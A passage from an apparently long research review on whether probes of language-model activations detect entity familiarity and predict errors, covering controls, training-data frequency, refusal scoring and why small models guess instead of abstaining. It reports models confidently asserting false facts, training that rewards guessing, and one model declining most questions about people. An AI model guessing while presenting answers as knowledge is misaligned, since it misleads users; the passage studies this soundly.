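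A stricter control compares several answers to the same question, which holds topic and difficulty constant. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) recommends reporting an AUROC calculated only from pairs of such answers, because an ordinary AUROC can reward a detector for finding hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much this control can matter in a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, token probabilities and question features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did (0.681 and 0.683). Between two answers to the same question, the probabilities and question features scored 0.515, and the hidden states added 0.243.

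This control doesn't work for a probe at the prompt point, because the probe gives one score per question and would get exactly 0.5 however good it was. The closest equivalent for familiarity is to keep the question the same and change only the name, as Brzezinka did. The name is then the only part of the text that could reveal the label, so his letter-sequence classifier serves much the same purpose as sBERT.

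### Changing the dataset

A shortcut that works on one dataset should fail on another where the pattern behind it is absent. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. They tested five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Unlike Brzezinka, they took measurements while the model was generating its answer.

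The table shows the AUROC for six of these inputs. The figures for the same dataset are averages over all five models, while those for other datasets come only from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last token's activation in the final layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
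| Attention to the question relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

A probe trained on the full activations does best on familiar data but loses most of its advantage over guessing when the format changes. A probe trained on internal variance does less well on familiar data, but its performance hardly drops. Internal variance consists of token entropy and two measures of how much a model's activations differ from layer to layer. With only these three inputs, the probe has little room to learn the many dataset-specific details that a probe with thousands of inputs can pick up. Srey and colleagues also found that replacing the linear probe with a larger neural network generally made transfer worse.

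The last two rows look odd. The covariance determinant, one of the two layer measures, does better on new datasets than on its original dataset, and token entropy falls below 0.5. Srey and colleagues explain that a probe with a single input mainly learns a direction, such as whether a higher value means a right or a wrong answer. That direction can reverse between datasets. A probe that learned the wrong direction puts most pairs in the wrong order, and an apparent gain on a new dataset may only mean that the learned direction happened to be right for that dataset.

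Brzezinka's dispersion statistics measure the spread of activity over neurons within one layer, so these results do not apply to them directly, but they do suggest a risk that the direction of the signal reverses between domains. In the four-model study, he reports the AUROC in whichever direction works better, so the scores would not show such a reversal. It would still matter for a monitor, which has to fix the direction in advance.

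The ranking of inputs was also different in Gemma 3 12B, and none of the five models was small. Kazei's results for smaller models are similarly mixed. In Llama 3.2 3B, a correctness probe applied to another dataset without retraining kept about 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the most common label. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, that advantage collapsed.

### Controls that a credible result should report

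Brzezinka's two studies include most of the controls below that apply to familiarity, but neither tests entities that appeared after the models' training. A credible result should report:

- the score of a classifier that sees only the length and letters of the names
- separate results for famous, obscure, invented and newly known entities
- results for at least one other wording of the question, using names that the probe has not seen
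- for probes that predict errors, the score of a classifier that sees only the question
- a permutation test that repeats every choice, including layer, statistic, direction and clipping
- the score on names that played no part in those choices
- the score on a second dataset, with the probe's weights and direction unchanged

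## Does the signal show what the model knows, or how often it has seen a name?

Even a familiarity score that passed all these controls could reflect either what the model knows about a person or how often the person's name occurred in training. Robert Lewandowski's name occurs in far more text than a lower-league player's, and the same text supplies the facts about him, so a score that tracked only name frequency would still tend to be high for people the model knows a lot about. Cases where the name is common but the model lacks the fact in question, as with Lewandowski's invented world championship, can distinguish the two.

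### Frequency and the recall of facts

Researchers can count how often terms occur in a model's training text only when that text is public. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted terms for OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the older GPT-J (1, 7 and 6 billion parameters) to study why models recall some kinds of fact in a simpler way than others.

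When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many nonlinear steps lie between the vector for the musician's name and the vector that yields the answer. For some kinds of fact, one linear formula nevertheless approximates the whole computation:

o ≈ W s + b

Here *s* is the vector at the name in a middle layer, and *o* is the last layer's vector just before the answer. The matrix *W* and the constant vector *b* are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples of each relation. They edited one musician's vector so that, if the formula holds, the model should name another musician's instrument. They scored each relation by the share of edits that worked.

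Over 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms occurred together in training, and at 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone. The pair count better reflects how often the model read the fact than how often it read the name, so simple recall seems to depend more on exposure to facts than to names. Scores typically exceeded 0.9 once the two terms had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training for relations that had already passed the threshold.

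A model can also recall facts without this linear structure. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, although the relation's score was 44 percent and stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average.

The link between frequency and structure is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use measures of how well the formula works to estimate how often the answer to a question occurs in the training text. About 70 percent of their estimates for OLMo-7B were within a factor of ten of the real count. An estimator fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J was that close 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for one using token probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates can still be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question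 was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

### Page views in twelve models

Merullo and colleagues' scores describe whole relations, so they don't show whether a familiarity probe tracks the frequency of individual names. Brzezinka's twelve-model study comes closer to testing this. For each model, he trained a probe at the prompt point to separate the most popular 30% of his Polish entities from invented ones, then compared the probe's ranking of all the real entities with their ranking by Wikipedia page views.

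The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A correlation of 0.35 roughly means that the more-viewed of two random entities gets the higher familiarity score about 62 percent of the time. The figure is about 70 percent for a correlation of 0.57 and about 54 percent for 0.11.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
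| Bielik | 1.5, 4.5, 7, 11 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.44, 0.57 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.41, 0.38 |
| PLLuM | 4, 8, 12 | 0.29, 0.36, 0.28 | 0.00, 0.28, 0.27 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, 12 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.19 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 14 | 0.08, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.13 |

Familiarity therefore rises with page views in the two families adapted to Polish and hardly at all in the other two. Brzezinka used popular entities as his examples of real ones, which biases the probes toward popularity. But he did this for every model, so it cannot explain the differences between families.

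These correlations are well below the 0.75 he found in a pilot with his earlier list of names. That list has only famous and obscure names, with none in between. This inflates the correlation, as it did for page views and mentions in OLMo's training text. He reports that the correlation persisted among the famous names alone but gives no figure. The newer correlations are more informative. They are probably too low, though, because page views are a poor guide to how often rare names occur in training.

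Qwen3-14B's results show why a test with invented names should be paired with one that compares real entities of different popularity. The model's probe separates real from invented names well, but the probe's familiarity scores are almost unrelated to popularity. The model also answers questions about these entities badly, getting only 16 percent right even for the most popular tenth, compared with 68 percent for the 11-billion-parameter Bielik. If the probe were detecting how much Qwen3 had read about each entity, popular entities should score at least slightly higher. The probe may rely more on spelling, since the names' letters alone partly separate real names from invented ones.

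### Model size or training text?

The smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has a correlation of 0.35, three times that of Qwen3-14B, which is about nine times as large. Size alone therefore doesn't produce a graded signal for Polish entities. But the two families differ in architecture, tokenizer and much else, so this comparison doesn't prove that the training text causes the difference.

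PLLuM allows a better comparison, because its developers started from existing models and trained them further on Polish text. Brzezinka measured two of those starting models as well:

| Starting model | Before | After Polish training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 | 0.359 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.102 | 0.277 |

The earlier and later models in each pair have the same architecture, tokenizer and size. The correlation for dispersion also rose, by 0.22 in the first pair and 0.09 in the second. The PLLuM models also went through chat training, which may account for part of the change, but the increases are good evidence that the signal depends on the text a model was trained on.

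Brzezinka also calculated how likely the overall pattern would be by chance. All seven Polish-adapted models have higher probe correlations than any of the other five, and only one of the 792 ways to choose seven models from twelve gives this split. But models from the same family share most of their training text, so they are not independent. If we count families instead, there are only six ways to choose two of the four, so even a perfect split would happen by chance one time in six. The before-and-after pairs are therefore the stronger evidence.

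A model's size still seems to affect how much it learns from its training text. In the Bielik family, the probe's correlation rises steadily from the smallest model to the largest, but in PLLuM the 12-billion-parameter model has a lower correlation than the 4-billion-parameter one. OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B before its recall became reliably linear. Mozafari and colleagues also found that the OLMo models' judgments of which entity is more popular follow counts in the training text more closely than they follow page views, most clearly in the larger models.

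The entities are all Polish, so these results don't establish that Qwen3 is poor at registering familiarity in general. Its curve might well rise for Chinese athletes or cities.

### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

Training on more Polish text makes more names familiar to a model and also teaches it more facts, so correlations with page views cannot separate exposure from knowledge. Brzezinka tested this more directly in his four-model study by also checking the models' answers about the 42 famous athletes. The last two columns of the table show the number of athletes for whom all five sampled answers passed, with one column for the strict judge and one for the softer judge.

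| Bielik parameters | Probe, famous vs. invented athletes | Correlation with page views | Strict judge | Softer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0.35 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 0.43 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 0.44 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 0.57 | 19 | 33 |

The probe identifies famous athletes even in a model that cannot give a fully correct set of answers about any athlete. Brzezinka says familiarity and reliability scale differently, since the familiarity signal is near its ceiling at every model size while reliability rises steeply. His later correlations with page views weaken that claim, because the familiarity signal also grows with model size on this graded test, which leaves room for improvement.

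Next, looking only at the famous athletes, he tested whether a probe or a dispersion statistic could separate those a model described correctly from those it got wrong, as it should if it detected knowledge of facts. Using the softer judge's labels, he tried every model with three definitions of "correct". In four of the twelve combinations, one group had fewer than eight athletes, so he gives those results little weight. The table shows the AUROCs for the other eight combinations. The last column shows the score a probe reached after he shuffled the labels once.

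| Parameters | Correct samples required | Athletes wrong / right | Dispersion | Probe | Probe, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.716 | 0.824 | 0.666 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.677 |
| 4.5 billion | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| 4.5 billion | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.675 |
| 7 billion | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.748 | 0.706 | 0.819 |
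| 7 billion | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.728 |
| 7 billion | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| 11 billion | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.681 | 0.929 | 0.744 |

The AUROC of 0.929 comes from comparing nine athletes the model got wrong with 33 it got right. That makes only 297 pairs, so a single athlete in the smaller group can move the AUROC by up to 0.11. If the labels were random, the AUROC of one score chosen in advance would fall between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95 percent of experiments, and the best of some fifty layers would often exceed 0.72.

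The scores are also unstable. In the 7-billion-parameter model, requiring four correct samples instead of five moves six athletes from "wrong" to "right", and the probe's score rises from 0.706 to 0.897. In the smallest model, relaxing the rule from four samples to three moves eight athletes, and the probe's score falls from 0.824 to 0.584, below the score for shuffled labels. If the probe were detecting a real signal for correctness, its score should not change this much with small changes in the definition.

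Dispersion does no better than first-token entropy in the 11-billion-parameter model (0.681 against 0.701), and it works best there in one of the first layers, where the model has done little processing. Brzezinka concludes that nobody has demonstrated a reliable signal for correctness in these models. This doesn't rule one out, because a test with only 42 famous athletes could miss a moderate signal. Semantic entropy looks better at finding errors, but in this study it was also tested on obscure and invented athletes, which made its task easier.

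### Errors that use real associations

A model may have particular trouble with famous people because it has stored many associations with them, some of which lead to the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago". A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" rather than "Honolulu". If it completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it probably has no such association to draw on.

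To study the two kinds of error separately, the researchers needed a way to tell them apart. They used the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, and this procedure:

1. Have the model complete 12,293 statements about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Run the model again, but block attention to the person's name, so that later tokens cannot copy information from it.
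3. Measure how far the probabilities for the next token shift.
4. Take the average shift for right answers as a threshold. Call a wrong answer "associated" if its shift is larger, and "unassociated" if not.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

shift = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average of the two entropies

Suppose a model gives "Chicago" 90 percent and "Boston" 10 percent. If blocking the name reverses these figures, the averaged probabilities are 50 and 50, and the shift is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If blocking only changes them to 80 and 20, the shift is 0.01 bits, so the answer hardly depended on the person's name.

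LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
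| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well and associated errors badly. Agreement among repeated answers, for example, scores 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues found the same gap when they tried to train the models to decline. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the person, not whether what it recalls is true.

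Page views, shown in the last row, require no access to the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as a probe trained on its activations. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be the person's obscurity. Among the least-viewed people, 94 percent of the answers were unassociated errors, 1 percent were associated errors and 5 percent were right. Among the most-viewed people, the figures were 34, 14 and 52 percent. Associated errors are concentrated among the people users are most likely to ask about, although even there they make up less than a third of the errors.

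### What attention blocking builds into the result

The labels come from an intervention on the model, so some of the findings follow from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues found that information flows strongly from the name to the end of the prompt for right answers and associated errors, and weakly for unassociated errors. The labels select for this difference, as the researchers acknowledge, so the attention probe's score of 0.92 on unassociated errors is unsurprising.

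The same is partly true of the last token. If little information reaches it from the name, its vector will mostly reflect the wording of the question, so the vectors for unassociated errors should be similar to one another. In LLaMA's 25th layer, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for right answers and for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues treat their last-token experiments as independent support, but much of what that token contains comes through attention.

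The probe on the name itself is better evidence because the model computes those activations before the blocked step, so the labels do not determine them directly. The probe's score of 0.91 for unassociated errors suggests that the model processes the names of people it knows little about differently from the start. The vectors for those names were also about 5 percent shorter in the middle layers.

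The labels did not guarantee the poor scores on associated errors. The researchers selected errors that depend on the name as much as right answers do, which removed one cue, but the activations could still have contained another sign of falsehood. Probes trained specifically to find one reached at most 0.69. That is better than guessing, so the activations may contain some information about truth, but a monitor could not rely on it.

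The procedure separates errors that depend heavily on the name from all other errors, so an error labelled "unassociated" may still involve some association. Because the threshold is an average, many right answers must fall below it too, and these would be labelled "unassociated" if they were wrong.

### Associations with part of a name

Cheang and colleagues tested only models with at least 7 billion parameters. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created a similar problem in much smaller models. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and three other attributes, and trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on biographies of half of them. They also continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on such biographies.

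The researchers controlled how well a surname predicted a person's attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random. At ρ = 0 the surname was uninformative, and at ρ = 0.9 it gave the right answer about nine times in ten.

As ρ increased, every method tested became worse at detecting wrong answers, both in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2. The methods included token probabilities, attention scores and linear probes on the activations. Models trained with a high ρ also recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data, and larger models showed the same decline.

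These errors differ from the Obama example because the model's training data contained nothing about the people in the test. The model had learned only what usually goes with their surnames. If nine in ten people with a surname come from one city, high confidence that a stranger with that surname comes from there is reasonable. A detector based on confidence is then little help in identifying when the model has no information about the person.

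A probe trained to detect familiarity rather than errors might still mark such a person as new. Wang and colleagues trained their probes to detect errors, so their experiment doesn't test this. Their results do suggest a problem with treating a confident answer as evidence that an entity is familiar.

The researchers found a similar decline in much larger models on ordinary trivia questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the entities in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On the 20% of questions where these entities appeared together most often, most detectors did barely better than guessing for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B.

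### Predicting whether the model will recall a fact

Tamoyan and colleagues are more optimistic, because their probes predicted fairly well whether a model would recall a particular fact. The AUROC was 0.896 in Gemma 2 2B and only slightly higher in Gemma 2 9B, at 0.903. In Pythia, it was about the same with 12 billion parameters (0.846) as with 1.4 billion.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two research groups tested different mixtures of errors. Only 16 percent of LLaMA's errors in Cheang and colleagues' experiment were associated ones. A probe that scored 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest would average 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89 overall. A probe can therefore score high on ordinary errors while barely detecting associated ones. Cheang and colleagues' figures suggest that it would be hard to train a single probe to do this well on both, since adding associated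 errors to the training examples lowered performance from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

It is also unclear how well Tamoyan and colleagues' probe detects knowledge of individual facts. Their examples combine many entities with four relations for each entity type, and some relations are easier than others. If a model usually knows a film's genre but seldom its release year, a probe could often predict whether the model knows the answer from the relation alone. It could predict still more by also using how familiar the film is. A test of knowledge of individual facts would check whether the probe ranks the facts the model knows about a film above those it doesn't, after adjusting for the difficulty of each relation. Tamoyan and colleagues don't report such a test.

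Tests in Gemma 2 2B checked whether the probe still works when the prompt changes. Its accuracy fell only from 82 percent to about 80 when the name was in quotation marks, to 79 when an irrelevant sentence came before the statement, and to 76 when part of the prompt became a question.

The largest drop, to 65 percent, came from placing other true facts about the same entity before the statement. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that this dilutes the signal. Alternatively, the extra text may make the entity look familiar whether or not the model has stored the missing fact, which would make a probe that relied on familiarity less accurate.

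### Does familiarity predict errors better than page views do?

If the familiarity signal were only a copy of an entity's popularity, it should add nothing once page views are known. Brzezinka tested this with the real entities in his twelve-model study. He predicted whether a model's answers would be wrong, first from page views and domain alone, and then from these plus the probe's familiarity score. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the two predictions fit:

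Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with familiarity − log-likelihood without it)

Adding one useless variable would raise Λ above 3.84 in only 5 percent of samples. The improvement was significant for the 11-billion-parameter Bielik (p = 0.013, or a Λ of about 6.2) and for Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). Familiarity therefore carries some information about errors that page views lack.

That information could still reflect how often the model has seen a name, because page views cover only a recent year. A footballer who retired in 1990 may get few page views now but appear in thousands of old match reports. If the probe detects that exposure, it will predict errors better than page views do without detecting knowledge of any particular fact. Any imperfect measure of exposure has this problem. The Qwen3 result also rests on the very few entities that the model mostly described correctly.

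The probe's practical advantage over page views is also doubtful. Brzezinka reports that, for Bielik, the probe's score works better than page views for choosing which questions to answer, with values of 0.662 and 0.606. The measure is the average error rate as the system answers a growing share of the questions, so lower values are better, as they are elsewhere in his paper. Unless he lists the page-view figure first, page views did better than the probe, which contradicts his claim.

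### When a refusal counts as correct

Brzezinka used the probe to rank real entities by how likely the model was to answer wrongly about them. The AUROC was at least 0.72 for the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models, but only 0.409 for Gemma-4-12B. The familiarity signal seems to predict errors backwards in Gemma, where the entities with wrong answers looked slightly more familiar than those with right ones.

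This happened because the judge usually marked Gemma's refusals as correct. A refusal contains no false claim, but it doesn't show that the model knows the answer. Since Gemma mostly declines questions about unfamiliar entities, many of those questions ended up in the "right" group.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a probe perfectly sorts 100 athletes into 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar ones. The model declines to describe 40 of the unfamiliar athletes and describes the other 10 wrongly. It describes all the familiar athletes, 10 correctly and 40 wrongly. The AUROC for predicting errors then depends on what happens to the refusals:

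| Refusals | "Wrong" group | "Right" group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as wrong | 50 unfamiliar, 40 familiar | 10 familiar | 0.78 |
| left out | 10 unfamiliar, 40 familiar | 10 familiar | 0.60 |
| count as correct | 10 unfamiliar, 40 familiar | 40 unfamiliar, 10 familiar | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same model and probe, but the probe looks good when refusals are counted as wrong and worse than chance when they are counted as correct.

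For Gemma, leaving out the refusals raises the error rate from 60 to 90 percent. It also leaves only 13 of 149 entities with mostly correct answers, which Brzezinka considers too few to estimate an AUROC, so the result doesn't show whether the probe works on Gemma. Leaving out the refusals also removes the apparent advantage of methods that inspect the answer after the model has written it. Those methods seemed to work well on Gemma largely because they distinguished refusals from other answers.

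The judge did not treat refusals consistently. Brzezinka says it marked about 88 percent of them as correct, but also reports a count of 327 out of 543, which is 60 percent. A second judge, from a different developer, marked refusals as correct far less often. A third scoring, which had a separate "refused" category, agreed almost perfectly with his list of refusal phrases.

Many other studies have this problem. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 percent define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish such errors from expressed doubt, but only four said their own papers did.

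The researchers then tested existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations using some measure of uncertainty. On average, these gave their highest scores to answers that openly expressed doubt, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 and 0.43 for two kinds of confident error. The methods varied widely, so the exact gaps mean little. But if expressions of doubt and false statements both count as errors, a method that mainly recognizes "I'm not sure" can look like a good detector of false statements.

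Kim and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of confident error by testing whether a model could answer the question correctly at all. They reworded each question and varied the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produced the right answer, they treated the knowledge as accessible. With ten rewordings, at least one version produced the right answer for 62 percent of the questions that the models had first answered wrongly. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those using internal states were best at detecting the errors that no rewording corrected.

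A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, and a study that tests each fact only once will count many facts the model can recall as missing. But if one correct answer in several tries is enough, lucky guesses will count as knowledge. A model that guesses correctly 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Brzezinka's rule, which requires five correct answers out of five, is close to the opposite extreme. The same familiarity score could match what a model knows well under one of these rules and poorly under the other.

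## Why do small models answer when the entity is unfamiliar to them?

The four Bielik models almost never refuse or hedge when asked about unfamiliar athletes. Brzezinka used another language model to classify their 2,520 answers about athletes, and it labeled two as refusals and one as a hedge. Both refusals came from the 11-billion-parameter model, in answers about an obscure athlete and an invented one. The smallest model never refused, although its activations separate famous from invented athletes almost perfectly.

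In the twelve-model study, Brzezinka sampled 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family, 1,200 about real entities and 400 about invented ones. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never declined to answer. He counted refusals by searching for stock phrases in Polish, which can miss some. A shorter list of phrases in the four-model study had missed both of Bielik's refusals and wrongly flagged a song title as one. Two audits agreed with the newer list at least 95 percent of the time, so it is unlikely to have missed many refusals.

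Bielik may answer partly because it was prompted to do so in one sentence. Brzezinka did not test whether Bielik would decline more often if told to say when it was unsure. But Gemma-4-12B often declines under the same prompt, so the wording doesn't prevent refusals.

Some models decline to answer far more often than others without any special instruction. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters about more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. They invented the names by recombining parts of real ones, as in the holiday "Octave of Florian", and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gave a substantive answer 7.3 percent of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1 percent, and Gemma 3 12B 73.3 percent.

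On average, the models treated the invented concept as real in 33.4 percent of answers when asked what it meant, but in only 16.2 percent when asked whether it existed. Models of similar size can behave very differently, so size alone doesn't explain why Bielik answers. The models that declined most often also declined relatively often when asked about real concepts, so their low rates of treating invented concepts as real partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

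### Caution about people

How often Gemma-4-12B declines depends heavily on the kind of entity:

| Real entities | Answers declined |
|---|---|
| Writers | 64% |
| Athletes | 58% |
| Musicians | 52% |
| Cities | 3% |

Gemma-4-12B declines to answer about writers some twenty times as often as about cities. A weaker familiarity signal for people would not explain this difference, because in the four-model study, dispersion separated famous from invented names well for both cities and writers in the Gemma-4 models. Brzezinka suggests that the model has a policy of caution about biographies in addition to its familiarity signal. Developers have a reason to train such caution, because a false claim about a person can do more harm than one about a village, but his data do not show whether Google trained the model this way.

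Familiarity still seems to affect whether models decline questions about people. Without steering, Gemma-4-12B declined questions about obscure and invented athletes far more often than questions about famous ones. The twelve-model study provides similar evidence. If the model declined questions about invented cities as rarely as questions about real ones, its overall rate of 62 percent for invented entities means that it declined about 81 percent of questions about invented people.

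Questions about cities may also be easier to guess correctly. "A village in Poland" is a good guess for almost any Polish-sounding place name, but it is hard to guess a person's occupation from their name. Asking for a village's population would remove this advantage. If the model still answered, that would be better evidence that it is especially cautious about people.

Researchers could also test whether Gemma-4-12B's refusals to answer about obscure writers resemble its refusals of harmful requests. *Two Refusals or One?* found that the directions for safety refusals and for admitting ignorance were nearly perpendicular in a Llama model, with an average cosine of 0.049. Suppressing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98 to 16 percent, while admissions of ignorance stayed about the same (82 and 88 percent). If the same edit in Gemma-4-12B removed its refusals about obscure writers,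 those refusals would look more like a safety policy than a judgment about knowledge.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B

A study posted on LessWrong in 2026 concludes that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question is answerable but often fails to act on that information. The author gave the model the 3,369 questions in SelfAware and trained a linear probe on its activations at the last token of each prompt. The probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 percent, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. But the model abstained on only 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable questions, or 24.4 percent.

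However, the study's table shows that the model also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4 percent. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the model clearly did not abstain more often on the questions SelfAware labels unanswerable. By SelfAware's labels, the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 58 percent of the time, while always answering would have been correct 69 percent of the time.

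Some of the 641 abstentions may have been sensible, because many of the answerable questions are trivia that an 8-billion-parameter model may not know. Others may be labeling errors by the judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The author checked 15 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but even a judge that was wrong 18 percent of the time would get all 15 right about one time in twenty. A random sample of 15 would also include only about three of the 641 abstentions.

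Judge errors that were equally common on both kinds of question would shrink the difference between the two abstention rates but not reverse it. Errors that were more common on one kind could reverse it. For example, a model might reply to "Do you like to go to the mountains?" by saying that it has no preferences and then listing reasons people enjoy mountains. A small judge could easily count that as an answer.

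Another result also suggests noisy labels. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. Just before each answer, they calculated

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. The activations at the last token determine this margin, so a probe there should predict abstention well. In the LessWrong study, however, a probe for correct abstention reached at most 74.1 percent. The gap may be partly because the two studies used different questions, and errors by the judge would also lower the probe's score.

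The author found that the unanswerable questions the model answered lay slightly further toward the unanswerable end of the probed direction than those it declined. If the direction measured doubt, one would expect the opposite. The result makes more sense if the direction tracks the type of question, which is Seo and colleagues' objection to SelfAware. The most typical unanswerable questions may be matters of opinion, which a model can discuss without claiming to know the answer.

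The low abstention rate on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence about how models respond to unfamiliar entities. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer more than 90 percent of Jung and Gonen's questions about invented concepts, so it can decline when a name or term is unfamiliar.

### Rewards for guessing and missing examples

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing an athlete's sport correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining.

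In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) change this by giving abstention a reward *c* between 0 and 1. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than *c*. In one of their examples without such a reward, a model trained only to get maths problems right got stuck on a geometry problem and wrote that it would guess "1" because of time constraints. This supports the explanation for maths, but the evidence for unfamiliar entities is indirect because Brzezinka did not compare Bielik models trained with different rewards.

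A model may also have seen too few examples of people saying they don't know. The LessWrong author points out that people who don't know the answer to a question online usually don't reply. A model trained on such text therefore mostly sees questions followed by answers. The PLLuM models fit this account. Further training on Polish text strengthened their familiarity signal, but PLLuM-12B still never declined to answer, so learning which names are familiar is evidently not enough to teach a model to say when a name is unfamiliar.

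### A signal that does not reach the answer

Both kinds of training could leave a model with a familiarity signal that has little effect on whether it answers. Brzezinka interprets his results this way, and two studies that tested other kinds of questions offer some support.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on impossible maths and code problems, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A single direction in the activations separated possible from impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.939. The AUROC for maths problems in SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, was 0.880. Yet the models whose answers they examined almost never refused outright.

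The direction for impossibility was nearly perpendicular to the direction for safety refusals, with an average cosine of 0.087. In six comparisons, the cosine was generally low both before and after chat training. Du and Hu conclude that the models recognize impossible problems but do not pass this information to their trained refusal mechanism.

The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because later layers can read one direction and write to another, connecting directions that are perpendicular. Du and Hu's steering experiments are more informative. In the clearest cases, steering along the impossibility direction changed whether the model acknowledged the problem 33 to 52 percentage points more often than steering in a random direction. The signal can therefore affect the answer, although its effect is often too small without steering.

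Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce the decision to answer or decline. They used questions with no definitive answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. The margin between answering and declining separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones.

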